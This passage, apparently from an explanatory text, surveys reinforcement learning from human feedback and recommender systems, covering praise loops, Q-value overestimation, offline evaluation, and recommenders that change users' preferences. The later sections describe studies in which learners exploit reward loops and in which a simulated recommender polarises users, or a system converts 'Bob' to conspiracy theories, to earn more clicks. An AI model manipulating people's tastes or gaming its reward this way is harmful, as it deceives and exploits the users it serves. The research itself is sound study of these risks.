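The evidence that users fell silent because they were content is suggestive at best. It comes mainly from two users, and the researchers inferred their contentment from the match between Cobot's policy and the rewards those users had given earlier. A user who had lost interest would have left the same record. In a longer account, *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) call the project perhaps the first successful use of reinforcement learning in such a complex online social setting, but accept that the setting clearly violated standard assumptions such as stationary rewards.

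Cobot's learner used a variant of a policy gradient method, so the experiment is evidence about human rewards, not Q-learning. A Q-learner would probably have handled the silence worse. Suppose M rewards every roll call with 1 until the estimate reaches 1, then stops. If silence counts as 0, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0, each further roll call lowers the estimate by a tenth of its current value. If the next-best action has an estimate of 0.3, the learner switches to it after 12 silent roll calls, although M still wants roll calls. The simplest policy gradient method makes no update when the reward is 0, so it would carry on with roll calls. A Q-learner could do the same by skipping the update whenever a user is silent, but then its estimates wouldn't change when a user went quiet out of boredom.

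### Praise for getting better

Fatigue could also explain why trainers give less feedback over time. It can't explain the result of an experiment by MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, because that result concerns whether people praise or scold, not how often they respond.

Online workers were asked to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider from −50, for punishments such as a mild shock, to 50, for treats. Everyone in a group saw the same three walks, whatever feedback they gave. On the third walk, the dog in every group avoided the green squares but took a roundabout route. The groups differed only in the first two walks.

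| First two walks | Average feedback on the first step of the last walk |
|---|---|
| Straight through the green squares | 9.8 |
| The same roundabout route | −18.3 |
| The shortest permitted route | −10.8 |

People whose dog had been doing worse praised it for a step, while the others scolded their dog for the same step in the same place. A reward that depends only on the state and the action can't reproduce this difference.

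MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the advantage function,

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of the learner's usual behaviour in that state. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 1, the roundabout route 2 and the shortest route 3. Taking the roundabout route has an advantage of 1 for a dog that usually crosses the green squares and −1 for a dog that usually takes the shortest route. For a dog that always takes the roundabout route, the advantage is 0. As a dog adopts the best route, the advantage of that route shrinks to 0, which would explain why trainers' praise fades.

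The feedback fits the prediction only loosely. The trainers whose dog had always taken the roundabout route should have given feedback near 0, but on average they scolded it. They may have been comparing its route with the shortest one as well as with the routes it had taken before.

A Q-learner that treats such feedback as a reward can return to a worse behaviour because its estimates still reflect old praise. While the dog still crosses the green squares, the roundabout route earns 1 and its estimate rises towards 1. Later the dog discovers the shortest route, which also earns 1 at first. As that route becomes a habit, the praise for it fades and its estimate falls towards 0. The roundabout route still has its old estimate of nearly 1, so the dog goes back to it until new scolding lowers that estimate.

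### Loops of praise

People's praise also tends to reward a learner for going back and repeating the same steps. Suppose an owner wants her dog to walk up a path to the house and gives him a biscuit for every step towards the door. If the dog takes each biscuit as a sign that the step was correct, he ends up in the house, but if he wants as many biscuits as possible, he turns back before the door and walks up the path again.

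Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether people teach this way in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. They asked 39 people to help train dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Each person responded to 24 single moves on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers added up the responses along a six-step loop. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged 1.20, so a dog that maximised its reward could keep gaining reward by repeating the loop.

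Of the 39 participants, 17 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 praised the dog for staying on the path even when it was walking away from the house, which gives the dog an even easier loop to repeat for praise. The participants expected dogs to take later rewards into account, since 92% said that a dog would accept two scoldings to get praise four times. They seem to have used praise to tell the dog that a move was right, without considering what it would do to get more praise.

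Another 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days, with its improvement scripted in advance. Of these, 24 still gave positive totals along the loop, and the average fell to 0.67. They praised the dog less as it improved but kept giving some praise after it had walked perfectly for two days.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) extended this work to three sets of experiments. In one set, people taught real learning algorithms, some of which maximised reward while others treated feedback as a signal. Across all three sets, people showed a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments as messages.

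Research on how people expect punishment to work supports the same conclusion. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that causes the recipient no loss to work as well as one that does, provided it conveys a message. Mott and Solomon (2025) found that people's predictions of how a recipient would behave depended on which kind of punishment the recipient believed they had received, even when that belief was wrong. Neither study establishes that punishment works this way.

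These findings apply mainly to buttons such as "not interested", because most clicks on a recommender are not attempts to teach it. A viewer who presses such a button probably means she wants no more videos of that kind. Suppose a Q-learner with α = 0.1 and γ = 0 has an estimate of 0.5 for the video and counts the press as a reward of −1. The estimate drops to 0.35. If the next-best video has an estimate of 0.3, the learner recommends the unwanted video again.

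### TAMER and COACH

One remedy for loops is to change how people teach. Fido's owner could give a biscuit only when the dog enters the house, or punish each step back enough to cancel the reward for the step forward. The first option makes learning slow again because the reward is distant. The second requires the owner to track rewards and punishments carefully, which people in these experiments mostly didn't do.

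The other remedy is to change what the learner does with the feedback. TAMER, developed by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest prediction. It uses only immediate feedback, so it resembles Q-learning with γ = 0, and Fido would have no reason to turn back for more biscuits. COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, is a policy gradient method that uses the trainer's feedback in place of a calculated advantage. Positive feedback makes an action more probable, negative feedback makes it less probable, and no feedback leaves its probability unchanged.

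They compared both with Q-learning on a simulated grid, where the learner had to reach a goal without crossing a row of forbidden cells. A program supplied three kinds of feedback in place of people, and each combination was run 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at the goal, −1 for a forbidden cell | Learned the task well | Could fail to learn | Poor, but reasonable in a version that also credits earlier steps |
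| The same, plus 1 for every correct step | Performed badly because of loops | Best | Nearly as good |
| The advantage of each step over current behaviour | Mostly floundered, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

A short calculation explains the second row. The shortest permitted route takes nine steps and earns less than 15 in total. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 on every other step, which at the experiment's discount factor of 0.99 adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. Q-learning was therefore right to avoid the goal, given the reward it had. A policy-gradient method that maximised the same discounted total would have the same incentive. Each kind of feedback was designed to suit one of the algorithms, so the comparison doesn't establish which is best with real people. It does show how much the results depend on whether the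 algorithm matches the way people teach.

In TAMER, as in Q-learning, praise can discourage the behaviour it follows. The researchers used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after a single reward it moved forward. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the estimates were 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward, a single reward of 1 with a learning rate of 0.5 would lower the estimate for staying to 2.5, so moving forward would look better. Any method that estimates average feedback reacts this way to praise that is weaker than before. In COACH, by contrast, any positive reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to do so.

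With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithms worked, so an ordinary user might do less well.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH ignores the discount factor, so it can settle on a policy that gives distant rewards too much weight. They propose a variant, E-COACH, that gives less weight to feedback later in an episode. They prove that E-COACH converges whether the trainer's feedback is an ordinary reward, a label of correct or incorrect, or an advantage. The proof guarantees convergence only to a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best one, and it assumes a perfectly consistent trainer.

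The proof for correct-or-incorrect feedback also assumes that the task never ends, so a learner gets the highest total feedback by always acting correctly. If the task ends when the learner reaches the door, a learner that always acts correctly soon stops receiving feedback, and circling can again produce a higher total.

Few experiments use human trainers and realistic tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to neural networks, but *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the test tasks simplistic toy problems. The survey notes that experiments with policy shaping, another method that treats feedback as evidence about the right action, used a simulated trainer instead of people. A simulated trainer does not get bored and keeps giving feedback after the learner has got everything right.

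## Choosing the highest estimate from a large catalogue

Q-learning would have a problem even if a listener's feedback were honest, steady and tied only to the song. The learner has to pick one song from thousands or millions, using estimates that all contain some error. The max in the update takes the largest estimate, which in a large catalogue is often too high.

### The luckiest of 1,000 items

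Suppose a service has 1,000 items, all with a true click rate of 5%, and has shown each of them 100 times. It estimates an item's value as the share of showings that led to a click. The standard error, or typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is √(0.05 × 0.95/100), about 2.2 percentage points. Most estimates therefore lie between 3% and 7%, but a few items get far more clicks than expected by chance, and the highest estimate is most likely to be 13%. Picking the highest estimate introduces this bias, even though each item's estimate is unbiased on its own.

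All the items here are equally good, so choosing the luckiest one does no harm, but using its estimate in the update does. Suppose these items fill the second screen of a two-screen session, and γ is 0.75. The target for any choice on the first screen includes 0.75 × 0.13, or about 0.10, for the second screen, when the correct amount is about 0.04. That error of 0.06 is larger than the 0.05 an item on the first screen earns by itself. If there were an earlier screen, three quarters of the error would pass back to it.

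Overestimation can change the ranking of actions because the errors differ between states. Suppose one choice on the first screen leads to ten items with a true click rate of 6%, each shown 10,000 times, and another leads to the 1,000 items at 5%. The highest estimates on the two menus are about 6.4% and 13%. The second is more inflated because there is less data on each item, so a Q-learner prefers the worse menu.

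Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large the bias can be. If n actions are equally good and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, the maximum is too high on average by

ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

This bias is a third of ε for two actions and almost all of ε for 1,000. It disappears when the gap in value between the best action and the others is too large for the errors to close. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected little trouble in games, where few moves are good, and more in navigation, where many movements lead to equally useful places. A catalogue with hundreds of songs that a listener would like about equally is more like navigation.

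They also trained simulated robots to reach a goal worth 1. With one kind of neural network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1.

### Double Q-learning

Hado van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) demonstrated the bias on roulette. The learner could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away with nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is best. Q-learning updated every action in each round, and after 100,000 rounds it valued every bet at more than $22. Each bet leads back to the same table, so an overestimate in one round raises the targets in the next. The theorem guarantees that the estimates would eventually converge, but a gambler who followed them in the meantime would keep betting.

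His remedy is to keep two tables of estimates, A and B, and to use each experience to update only one of them, chosen at random. When the learner updates A, it uses A to choose the best next action but takes that action's value from B:

Q_A(s,a) ← Q_A(s,a) + α[r + γQ_B(s′,a\*) − Q_A(s,a)]

Here a\* is the action with the highest estimate in table A for the state s′. Updates to B swap the tables' roles. In the click example, each table's estimates would be based on 50 showings per item. An item that got lucky in A's showings is no more likely than any other to get lucky in B's, so B's estimate for it averages the correct 5%. On roulette, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning did.

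Van Hasselt calls double Q-learning "not a full solution" because it can underestimate instead. Suppose one of the 1,000 items has a true click rate of 8%. Table A will almost always choose a 5% item whose estimate happens to be too high, and B will value that item at about 5%, so the target is about three points too low. Double Q-learning corrects the value of the chosen item, but the service still has to show items more times to find the better one. Later variants try to balance overestimation against underestimation. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020), for instance, takes the lowest of several estimates for each action, then chooses the highest of these.

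Estimation errors of any kind can cause the bias, not just those from random rewards. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) showed this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, and found that DQN overestimated values on Atari games even though nothing in those games was random. In some games, scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their Double DQN uses an older copy of the network as the second table, but the copy shares many of the network's errors, so some overestimation remains. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two sets of Q-values instead, which reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games.

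Any system that picks the highest of many predictions will tend to overestimate the value of its choice, whether or not it uses Q-learning. In *Calibration Matters*, Fan, Si and Zhang (2022) found that an advertising model overestimated the click rates of the ads it selected by more than 3%. They decided against using a second model to correct this because it would double the cost of serving ads, and instead shrank the predictions towards their average. Q-learning adds a further problem because the inflated value becomes a training target for earlier states. A policy gradient method that learns from the rewards of whole sessions has no such target, though a lucky run of clicks can still push it towards a poor item.

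### A million items at 50 a day

Showing each item more often would reduce the errors, and the convergence theorem requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state. At 50 recommendations a day, one user would need 20,000 days, or about 55 years, to see a million items once. Showing her each item 100 times, as in the click example, would take about 5,500 years for a single state.

She would also dislike most of what she saw, because randomly chosen items rarely suit a particular person. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation*, warn that exploration may give users periods of bad recommendations. A listener may cancel her subscription during such a period, a risk that doesn't arise when an Atari agent loses thousands of games while learning.

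Services get enough data by pooling it across users. With 100,000 users, the same 50 recommendations a day per user would show every item five times daily. Treating all users as one person would again mean playing pop to everybody, so engineers usually share data only as far as tastes seem alike. A common method is matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and predicts a reaction by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If a listener's numbers are 0.9 for jazz and −0.4 for loudness, a quiet jazz record with 0.8 and −0.5 scores 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92, and a loud record with 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09. In practice, training finds the numbers, which needn't correspond to anything with a name.

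*Breaking the Cold-Start Barrier* (Zhao, 2025) used this method with data from a Dutch retailer. The data held 2.56 million purchases and returns by 563,495 customers across 242,020 products, or about one record for every 53,000 possible customer-product pairs. The model used ten numbers for each customer and ten for each product, so it had to learn about 8 million numbers instead of a separate value for each of the 136 billion pairs.

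The saving depends on assuming that each person's taste is a mixture of a few widely shared patterns. A jazz lover who can't stand live recordings doesn't fit this assumption if few other jazz lovers share her aversion. The system will predict that she likes live albums, and more data from other jazz lovers will only make the wrong prediction more stable. Her own reactions could correct it, but a list of ten numbers may be too short to represent the exception.

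Even with shared data, Zhao let the learner choose only from the 200 most popular products, and acknowledged that this might limit personalisation for people with unusual tastes. Double DQN did no better than plain DQN at choosing products that would reveal a new customer's preferences, with an average prediction error of 0.430 for both. Overestimation may have mattered little because there were so few actions. The reward was based on how accurately purchases and returns were predicted, so the experiment doesn't test whether customers liked the recommendations.

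### Learning from old logs

A service with a large log can try to avoid exploration by learning only from logged data, which researchers call offline reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes recommendation as especially suitable for this, partly because testing a bad policy on real customers can lose a lot of money. But learning only from a log removes the usual way of correcting overestimates. An ordinary Q-learner that overrates an item recommends it, gets few clicks and lowers its estimate, while an offline learner never gets that feedback.

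Suppose the old policy showed a hit 10,000 times, with a true click rate of 6%, and showed 500 obscure items ten times each, all with a true rate of 3%. Usually at least one obscure item gets three clicks, so its estimated rate is 30%. The learner picks it over the hit, which halves the service's clicks. The highest estimate tends to belong to an item that the old policy rarely showed, because the estimates for those items have the largest errors.

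A neural network also produces estimates for items missing from the log. *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2022) warns that small overestimates for such items can spread and grow without limit, as in the earlier example with one adjustable number w, and that the danger tends to increase with the number of actions. Double Q-learning offers limited protection because two networks trained on the same log may make the same error when estimating an item missing from it.

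Conservative, or pessimistic, methods handle the problem by distrusting whatever the log says little about. According to Shu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Balancing Revisited*, BCQ steers the learner away from actions that are rare in the data, CQL penalises the Q-values of actions missing from the data, and MOPO learns from a deliberately pessimistic model of the environment. A simple version of the idea subtracts two standard errors from every estimate, which gives these results for the hit, a lucky obscure item and an obscure item that is better than the hit:

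| Item | Times shown | True click rate | Estimate | After the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 10,000 | 6% | 6% | 5.5% |
| Lucky item | 10 | 3% | 30% | 1% |
| Overlooked item | 10 | 12% | 10% | −9% |

The learner now avoids the mistake by choosing the hit, but it also rejects the overlooked item, which is twice as good. If the service collects its next log with this policy, the log will contain no further evidence about the overlooked item. Pessimism therefore protects the service from bad surprises but also leads it to repeat the old policy's choices.

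Shu and colleagues try to balance the two. They train a model on the log to predict users' reactions, run it several times for each item, and use the variation between runs as a measure of uncertainty. Their reward is

predicted reaction − λ₁ × uncertainty + λ₂ × diversity bonus

The λs are weights. The second term discourages recommending items for which the model's predictions are uncertain, and the third encourages varied recommendations. The learner is an actor-critic method, a type of policy gradient method that also estimates values, so the comparison with CQL and BCQ doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

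They tested the system on three datasets, with sessions of at most 30 recommendations:

| Method | Shopping (Coat) | Music (Yahoo) | Short videos (KuaiRand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, which favours uncertain items | 73.7 | 66.8 | 1.7 |
| BCQ | 68.8 | 61.7 | 0.9 |
| CQL | 69.0 | 62.3 | 2.0 |
| Best earlier method that uses a model of the user | 76.2 | 68.4 | 13.5 |
| Shu and colleagues' method | 78.2 | 69.2 | 14.1 |

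The numbers are total rewards per session. UCB, a simple bandit method that favors options with uncertain rewards, beat both conservative methods on shopping and music. On videos, the methods that model the user scored far higher than the others, partly because their sessions lasted much longer. The gain from the new reward is less certain. Its lead over the best earlier method is smaller than the variation in its own results on every dataset except shopping, where the lead is only slightly larger. Removing the diversity terms cut the video score to 11.3. This variety doesn't test how real users react to new items, so the learner still depends on what its model could learn from the log.

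### Testing a policy without an answer key

Nobody knows the best possible videos to show a user over an evening, whereas the shortest way out of a maze can be known. Researchers therefore have to estimate how users would react to a new recommendation policy, preferably before deploying it.

Replay uses a log in which the service chose items at random. The researcher keeps only the cases where the new policy would have chosen the same item, and averages their rewards. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) describes this offline method for news recommendation. The method is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero. A million logged recommendations yield about 50,000 matches when there are 20 articles to choose from, but only about one when there are a million items. Matching whole sessions is even harder, because ten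 choices in a row from 20 articles all match by chance in only about one in 10 trillion sessions.

Importance weighting keeps every logged recommendation but multiplies its reward by the new policy's probability of making it divided by the old policy's. If the old policy played song B 10% of the time and the new one plays it 90% of the time, each reaction to B counts nine times. Reactions to song A, which drops from 90% to 10%, count a ninth each. The weights multiply over a session, so a session of ten plays of B would count about 3.5 billion times, but the old policy would produce one only once in 10 billion sessions. The estimate is right on average but varies enormously. If the old policy never played a song, the log contains no reactions to it to reweight.

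Simulators avoid this shortage of data because researchers can generate as many sessions as they need. Deffayet and colleagues see simulators as mainly useful for showing how a recommender behaves under chosen assumptions about users, including quantities that nobody can observe in real people, such as boredom. But if engineers train and test a policy on the same simulator, the policy can score highly by exploiting an error in the simulated users.

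Live tests give some users the new policy and others the old one. They measure real reactions, but they are expensive and need a lot of traffic. To reliably detect a rise in the click rate from 5% to 5.1%, a service needs roughly 760,000 recommendations in each group. Academic researchers seldom have access to a platform that large. Short tests can also miss effects that take months to appear.

### Predicting the next item

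Most researchers who tested reinforcement learning on recorded data used a simpler method, next-item prediction. They hid the next item a user clicked or bought and checked whether the system ranked it near the top. Deffayet and colleagues found this method in 22 of the 24 papers with offline tests that they identified at major conferences from 2017 to 2022. They object to the method for three reasons.

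Next-item prediction tests one step at a time, while reinforcement learning is supposed to improve whole sessions. The test also rewards a system for reproducing what users did under the old policy, even if something else would have pleased them more. It can also hide a serious overestimate. Suppose a system ranks the hidden item third out of a million and puts an absurd item first. This counts as a success on the test, but a real user would see the absurd item.

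The benchmark data may contain few long-term effects to learn from. *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks* (2022) found only slight long-term effects of feedback in the standard datasets and recommended comparing every new method with a simple greedy one, which considers only the next reward.

If the critique is right that the test doesn't measure what Q-learning is for, Q-learning shouldn't improve the scores, yet several papers reported that it did. Labarca, Parra and Toro Icarte (2024), in *On the Unexpected Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Recommendation*, investigated SQN, a design in which a network learns both to predict the next item and to estimate Q-values. The Q-values influence training, but the recommendations come from the next-item predictions. On one shop's data, adding Q-learning raised the share of purchases that the system ranked in its top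 five from 16.0% to 19.2%. The share reached 19.6% when the researchers replaced the max with the value of the item that came next in the log. A simple extra task, predicting how many items the user had interacted with so far, produced a similar gain. The improvement therefore probably came from a better summary of the user's history, not from a better policy.

In *Reassessing the Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems for Sequential Recommendation*, Rajapakse and Jannach reproduced the reported gains but found that properly tuned older supervised models did substantially better than the SQN models. On another shop's purchases, a simple method that copies from similar past sessions put the right item in its top five 62% of the time, compared with 33% for the better SQN model. These results undermine the earlier evidence for Q-learning in recommendation, but they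 don't show that it would do worse over whole sessions, because they measure next-item prediction, as the earlier results did.

Deffayet and colleagues suggest checking how far a new policy differs from the logged one, and trusting an estimate of its performance only where the two overlap. They concede that there is not yet a truly satisfactory way to test a policy entirely offline.

### Game scores and human reactions

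Overestimation also occurs in roulette and Atari, where the rewards are undisputed, so it isn't caused by subjective taste. Gaps in coverage and misleading logs can also cause trouble in a maze. But a learner can get more data far more easily from a simulated game than from a person. In the click example, showing each item 10,000 times would lower the highest estimate from about 13% to about 5.7%. That takes 10 million showings in total. A computer playing a million rounds an hour could collect that much data in ten hours, while one user seeing 50 recommendations a day would need almost 550 years.

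Estimating rarer reactions takes even more data. If users save an item on 0.5% of showings, the standard error after 100 showings is 0.7 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. Survey answers are even rarer. Kuaishou gets about 100 per million views, so collecting 100 for each of 1,000 videos would take a billion views.

The bias may never disappear if listeners' tastes change. A learner that tracks those changes with a constant learning rate of 0.1 has a typical error of 0.11 on a song that a listener enjoys half the time. Among 1,000 such songs, the highest estimate would usually be above 0.8, however long the learner ran.

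Overestimates are also easier to detect in a game. Van Hasselt and colleagues found DQN's overestimates by letting it play and comparing the predicted scores with the actual ones. A recommender's engineers can do the same with clicks, if they are willing to try the policy on users. The test would reveal an item with an estimated click rate of 13% and a true rate of 5%, but not an item that really is clicked 13% of the time because its title is misleading.

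## Recommendations that change what users want

A robot's step changes only its position, but a recommendation may change the person who receives it. Q-learning treats that change like any other move to a next state, s′, and values it by the reward that follows.

### When changing a taste pays

Suppose a viewer clicks on 50% of the varied news items a service shows her and on 20% of its partisan clips. Seeing one partisan clip permanently changes her taste, and she then clicks on 80% of them. If each click earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is γ, always showing varied news has an expected return of 0.5/(1 − γ), and always showing partisan clips has an expected return of 0.2 + 0.8γ/(1 − γ).

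| Discount factor γ | Varied news | Partisan clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 7.4 |

The service loses 0.3 of a click on the first clip and gains 0.3 on every later one, so changing what the viewer wants increases its discounted total of clicks whenever γ is above 0.5.

No real viewer's taste changes so fast. If her taste changes only after k clips, and she clicks on 20% of them until then, changing it yields more discounted reward than leaving it alone when the discount factor γ, raised to the power k, is above 0.5. At Pinterest's γ of 0.75, only changes that take one or two clips meet this condition. At 0.99, changes that take up to 68 clips meet it, and at 0.999, up to 692. A service that raises its discount factor to improve users' satisfaction over months therefore also rewards its recommender for changing their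 tastes slowly.

If the state records the viewer's taste, this example meets every condition that Watkins and Dayan's theorem places on the task. Boredom or drift can prevent Q-learning from finding the best policy for its reward, but here it finds that policy, which is to change the viewer's taste. A policy gradient method that maximised the same total would also be rewarded for changing it. Neither method needs to represent taste explicitly, only to have enough of the viewer's history to predict that clicks rise after certain recommendations.

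The calculation is also the same whether the change is good or bad. The numbers could equally describe a listener who struggles with her first opera, comes to love opera and is grateful that the service kept recommending it.

### A simulated polariser

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a Q-learner would discover such a policy. They compare the algorithm with one trained the same way in an imaginary world where recommendations can't affect what users want. By their definition, the algorithm exploits user tampering if the two would make different recommendations in at least one state.

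Their simulated service makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A user consists of three click probabilities:

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

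Each time a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on left-wing articles grows by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, up to a maximum of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, while centrists don't change.

The agent can't observe these probabilities. Its state holds six counts, which record how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of those the user has clicked. Each click earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.999. Evans and Kasirzadeh used a table of Q-values because a neural network lacks the convergence guarantee and might have settled on a harmless policy by accident.

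For left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, the agent recommended centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles, which the user was now much more likely to click. Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right swapped. The centrist user got recommendations in proportion to the original click probabilities, since there was nothing to gain from changing that user's preferences. The same phases appeared with four users who weren't included in training.

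A rough calculation explains the second phase. If an agent had identified the strong-left user before it started, recommending 30 left-wing articles would bring an expected 12 clicks. Starting with 11 right-wing articles would bring only 1.1 expected clicks from those, but if each multiplied her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by the average factor of 1.055, that chance would rise to about 72%. The remaining 19 articles, all left-wing, would then bring 13.7 expected clicks, for a total of 14.8.

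Evans and Kasirzadeh also tried a crude policy that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best, and it earned a similar reward. They consider this a further reason for concern, because training kept converging on the polarising policy even though a much less manipulative one was nearly as good. A designer could accept slightly fewer clicks to avoid manipulating users, but a Q-learner picks the action with the highest estimated value, however small the difference.

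The researchers wrote the polarisation into the simulation, so it isn't a finding. Their rule also makes manipulation easier, because articles from the other side never persuade anyone and a user who becomes keener on her own side doesn't click less on anything else. The experiment shows that Q-learning will find and use an effect like this if one exists, but it doesn't measure how common such effects are among real people.

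The rule has some basis in a 2018 field experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which Evans and Kasirzadeh cite. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, also describes the experiment. Conservatives' political positions could become more extreme after a bot showed them posts from the other side. The simulation extends this reaction to both sides and lets it build up within 30 articles.

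An early version of the paper concluded that a media recommender built only with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly unprofitable. The later version instead urges "significant caution" and acknowledges that the simulation reveals little about how tampering would appear on a real service. The researchers also hadn't tested deep Q-learning, the form companies would be likely to use.

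### Predicting and penalising the change

Before releasing a new policy, a company could try to predict how it would change users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this from ordinary logs. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from the sets of recommendations she was shown and the choices she made. Nobody can check these estimates directly, so engineers train the network so that its estimates, combined with an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, predict what users in the log chose next. They can then simulate users with the model and see how the estimated preferences change under a new policy.

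Designers need a standard for which changes in users' preferences are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use two "safe" reference points: the user's original preferences and the preferences she would have developed under random recommendations. They give each item she chooses three scores, one based on her preferences at that moment and one on each reference point, and train the recommender on the sum.

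In the example of the partisan clips, adding only the score by the viewer's original taste removes the incentive to change her. Varied news then earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 each time. A partisan clip earns 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 at first and 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 after the change, so the service never makes up the reward it loses on the first clip. But if the viewer came to click on 90% of the clips instead of 80%, changing her would again earn more in total at any γ above about 0.86, unless the engineers gave the original taste more weight. The added score would also stop the service from introducing the other listener to opera.

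Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose choices were more predictable if they held certain preferences, which made those users easier to satisfy. They compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained to maximise engagement over a whole session, with and without the two extra scores:

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by original preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
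|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with extra scores | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with extra scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving users to one narrow set of preferences. Judged by users' original preferences, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. With the extra scores, the recommender got 30% less engagement but stayed much closer to both reference points. All four recommenders used a policy gradient method, so the incentive to change users isn't unique to Q-learning.

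The good scores in the last row are partly circular, since the researchers trained that recommender on the same three numbers. A more useful result is that the method still worked when they trained it only on the model learned from logs. The combined score was 15.5, compared with 16.1 for training on the simulated users and 3.4 for a recommender trained on the learned model without the extra scores. But the learned model overestimated the scores of manipulative policies. It gave the long-term recommender without the extra scores a combined score of 8.9, when the correct figure was 6.3.

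The researchers set up the environment so that manipulation would be rewarded, as Evans and Kasirzadeh did in their experiment. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and modeling that dependence would take far more varied data. A feed of random items is an odd way to represent life without a recommender.

### Whose judgement counts

To apply the penalty, someone has to decide which version of the user to trust. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this decision explicit by extending the MDP. In its dynamic-reward MDP, a person has a cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function. An action can change θ as well as the ordinary state, so the same step can earn one reward by her judgement before the change and another by her judgement afterwards.

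The main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates being shown them at −100 before he is converted and at 100 afterward. If doing nothing counts as 0, a system that scores each step by Bob's view at the time gets −100 once and 100 at every later step. Converting him therefore scores higher than doing nothing if the system plans for more than two steps. With endless steps and a discount factor γ, it scores higher when γ is above 0.5.

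"Optimal" would still have a clear meaning if one policy were best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case has no such policy, because one Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories and the other wants it always to show them. Adding Bob's taste to the state, the usual remedy for a hidden or changing taste, would make each Bob's reactions predictable but wouldn't settle which Bob the system should serve.

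Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of settling it:

| Notion | Whose judgement scores each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | It can lock in her early views |
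| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | It gives up on helping her do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how she develops | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | It still rewards tricks that work at once |
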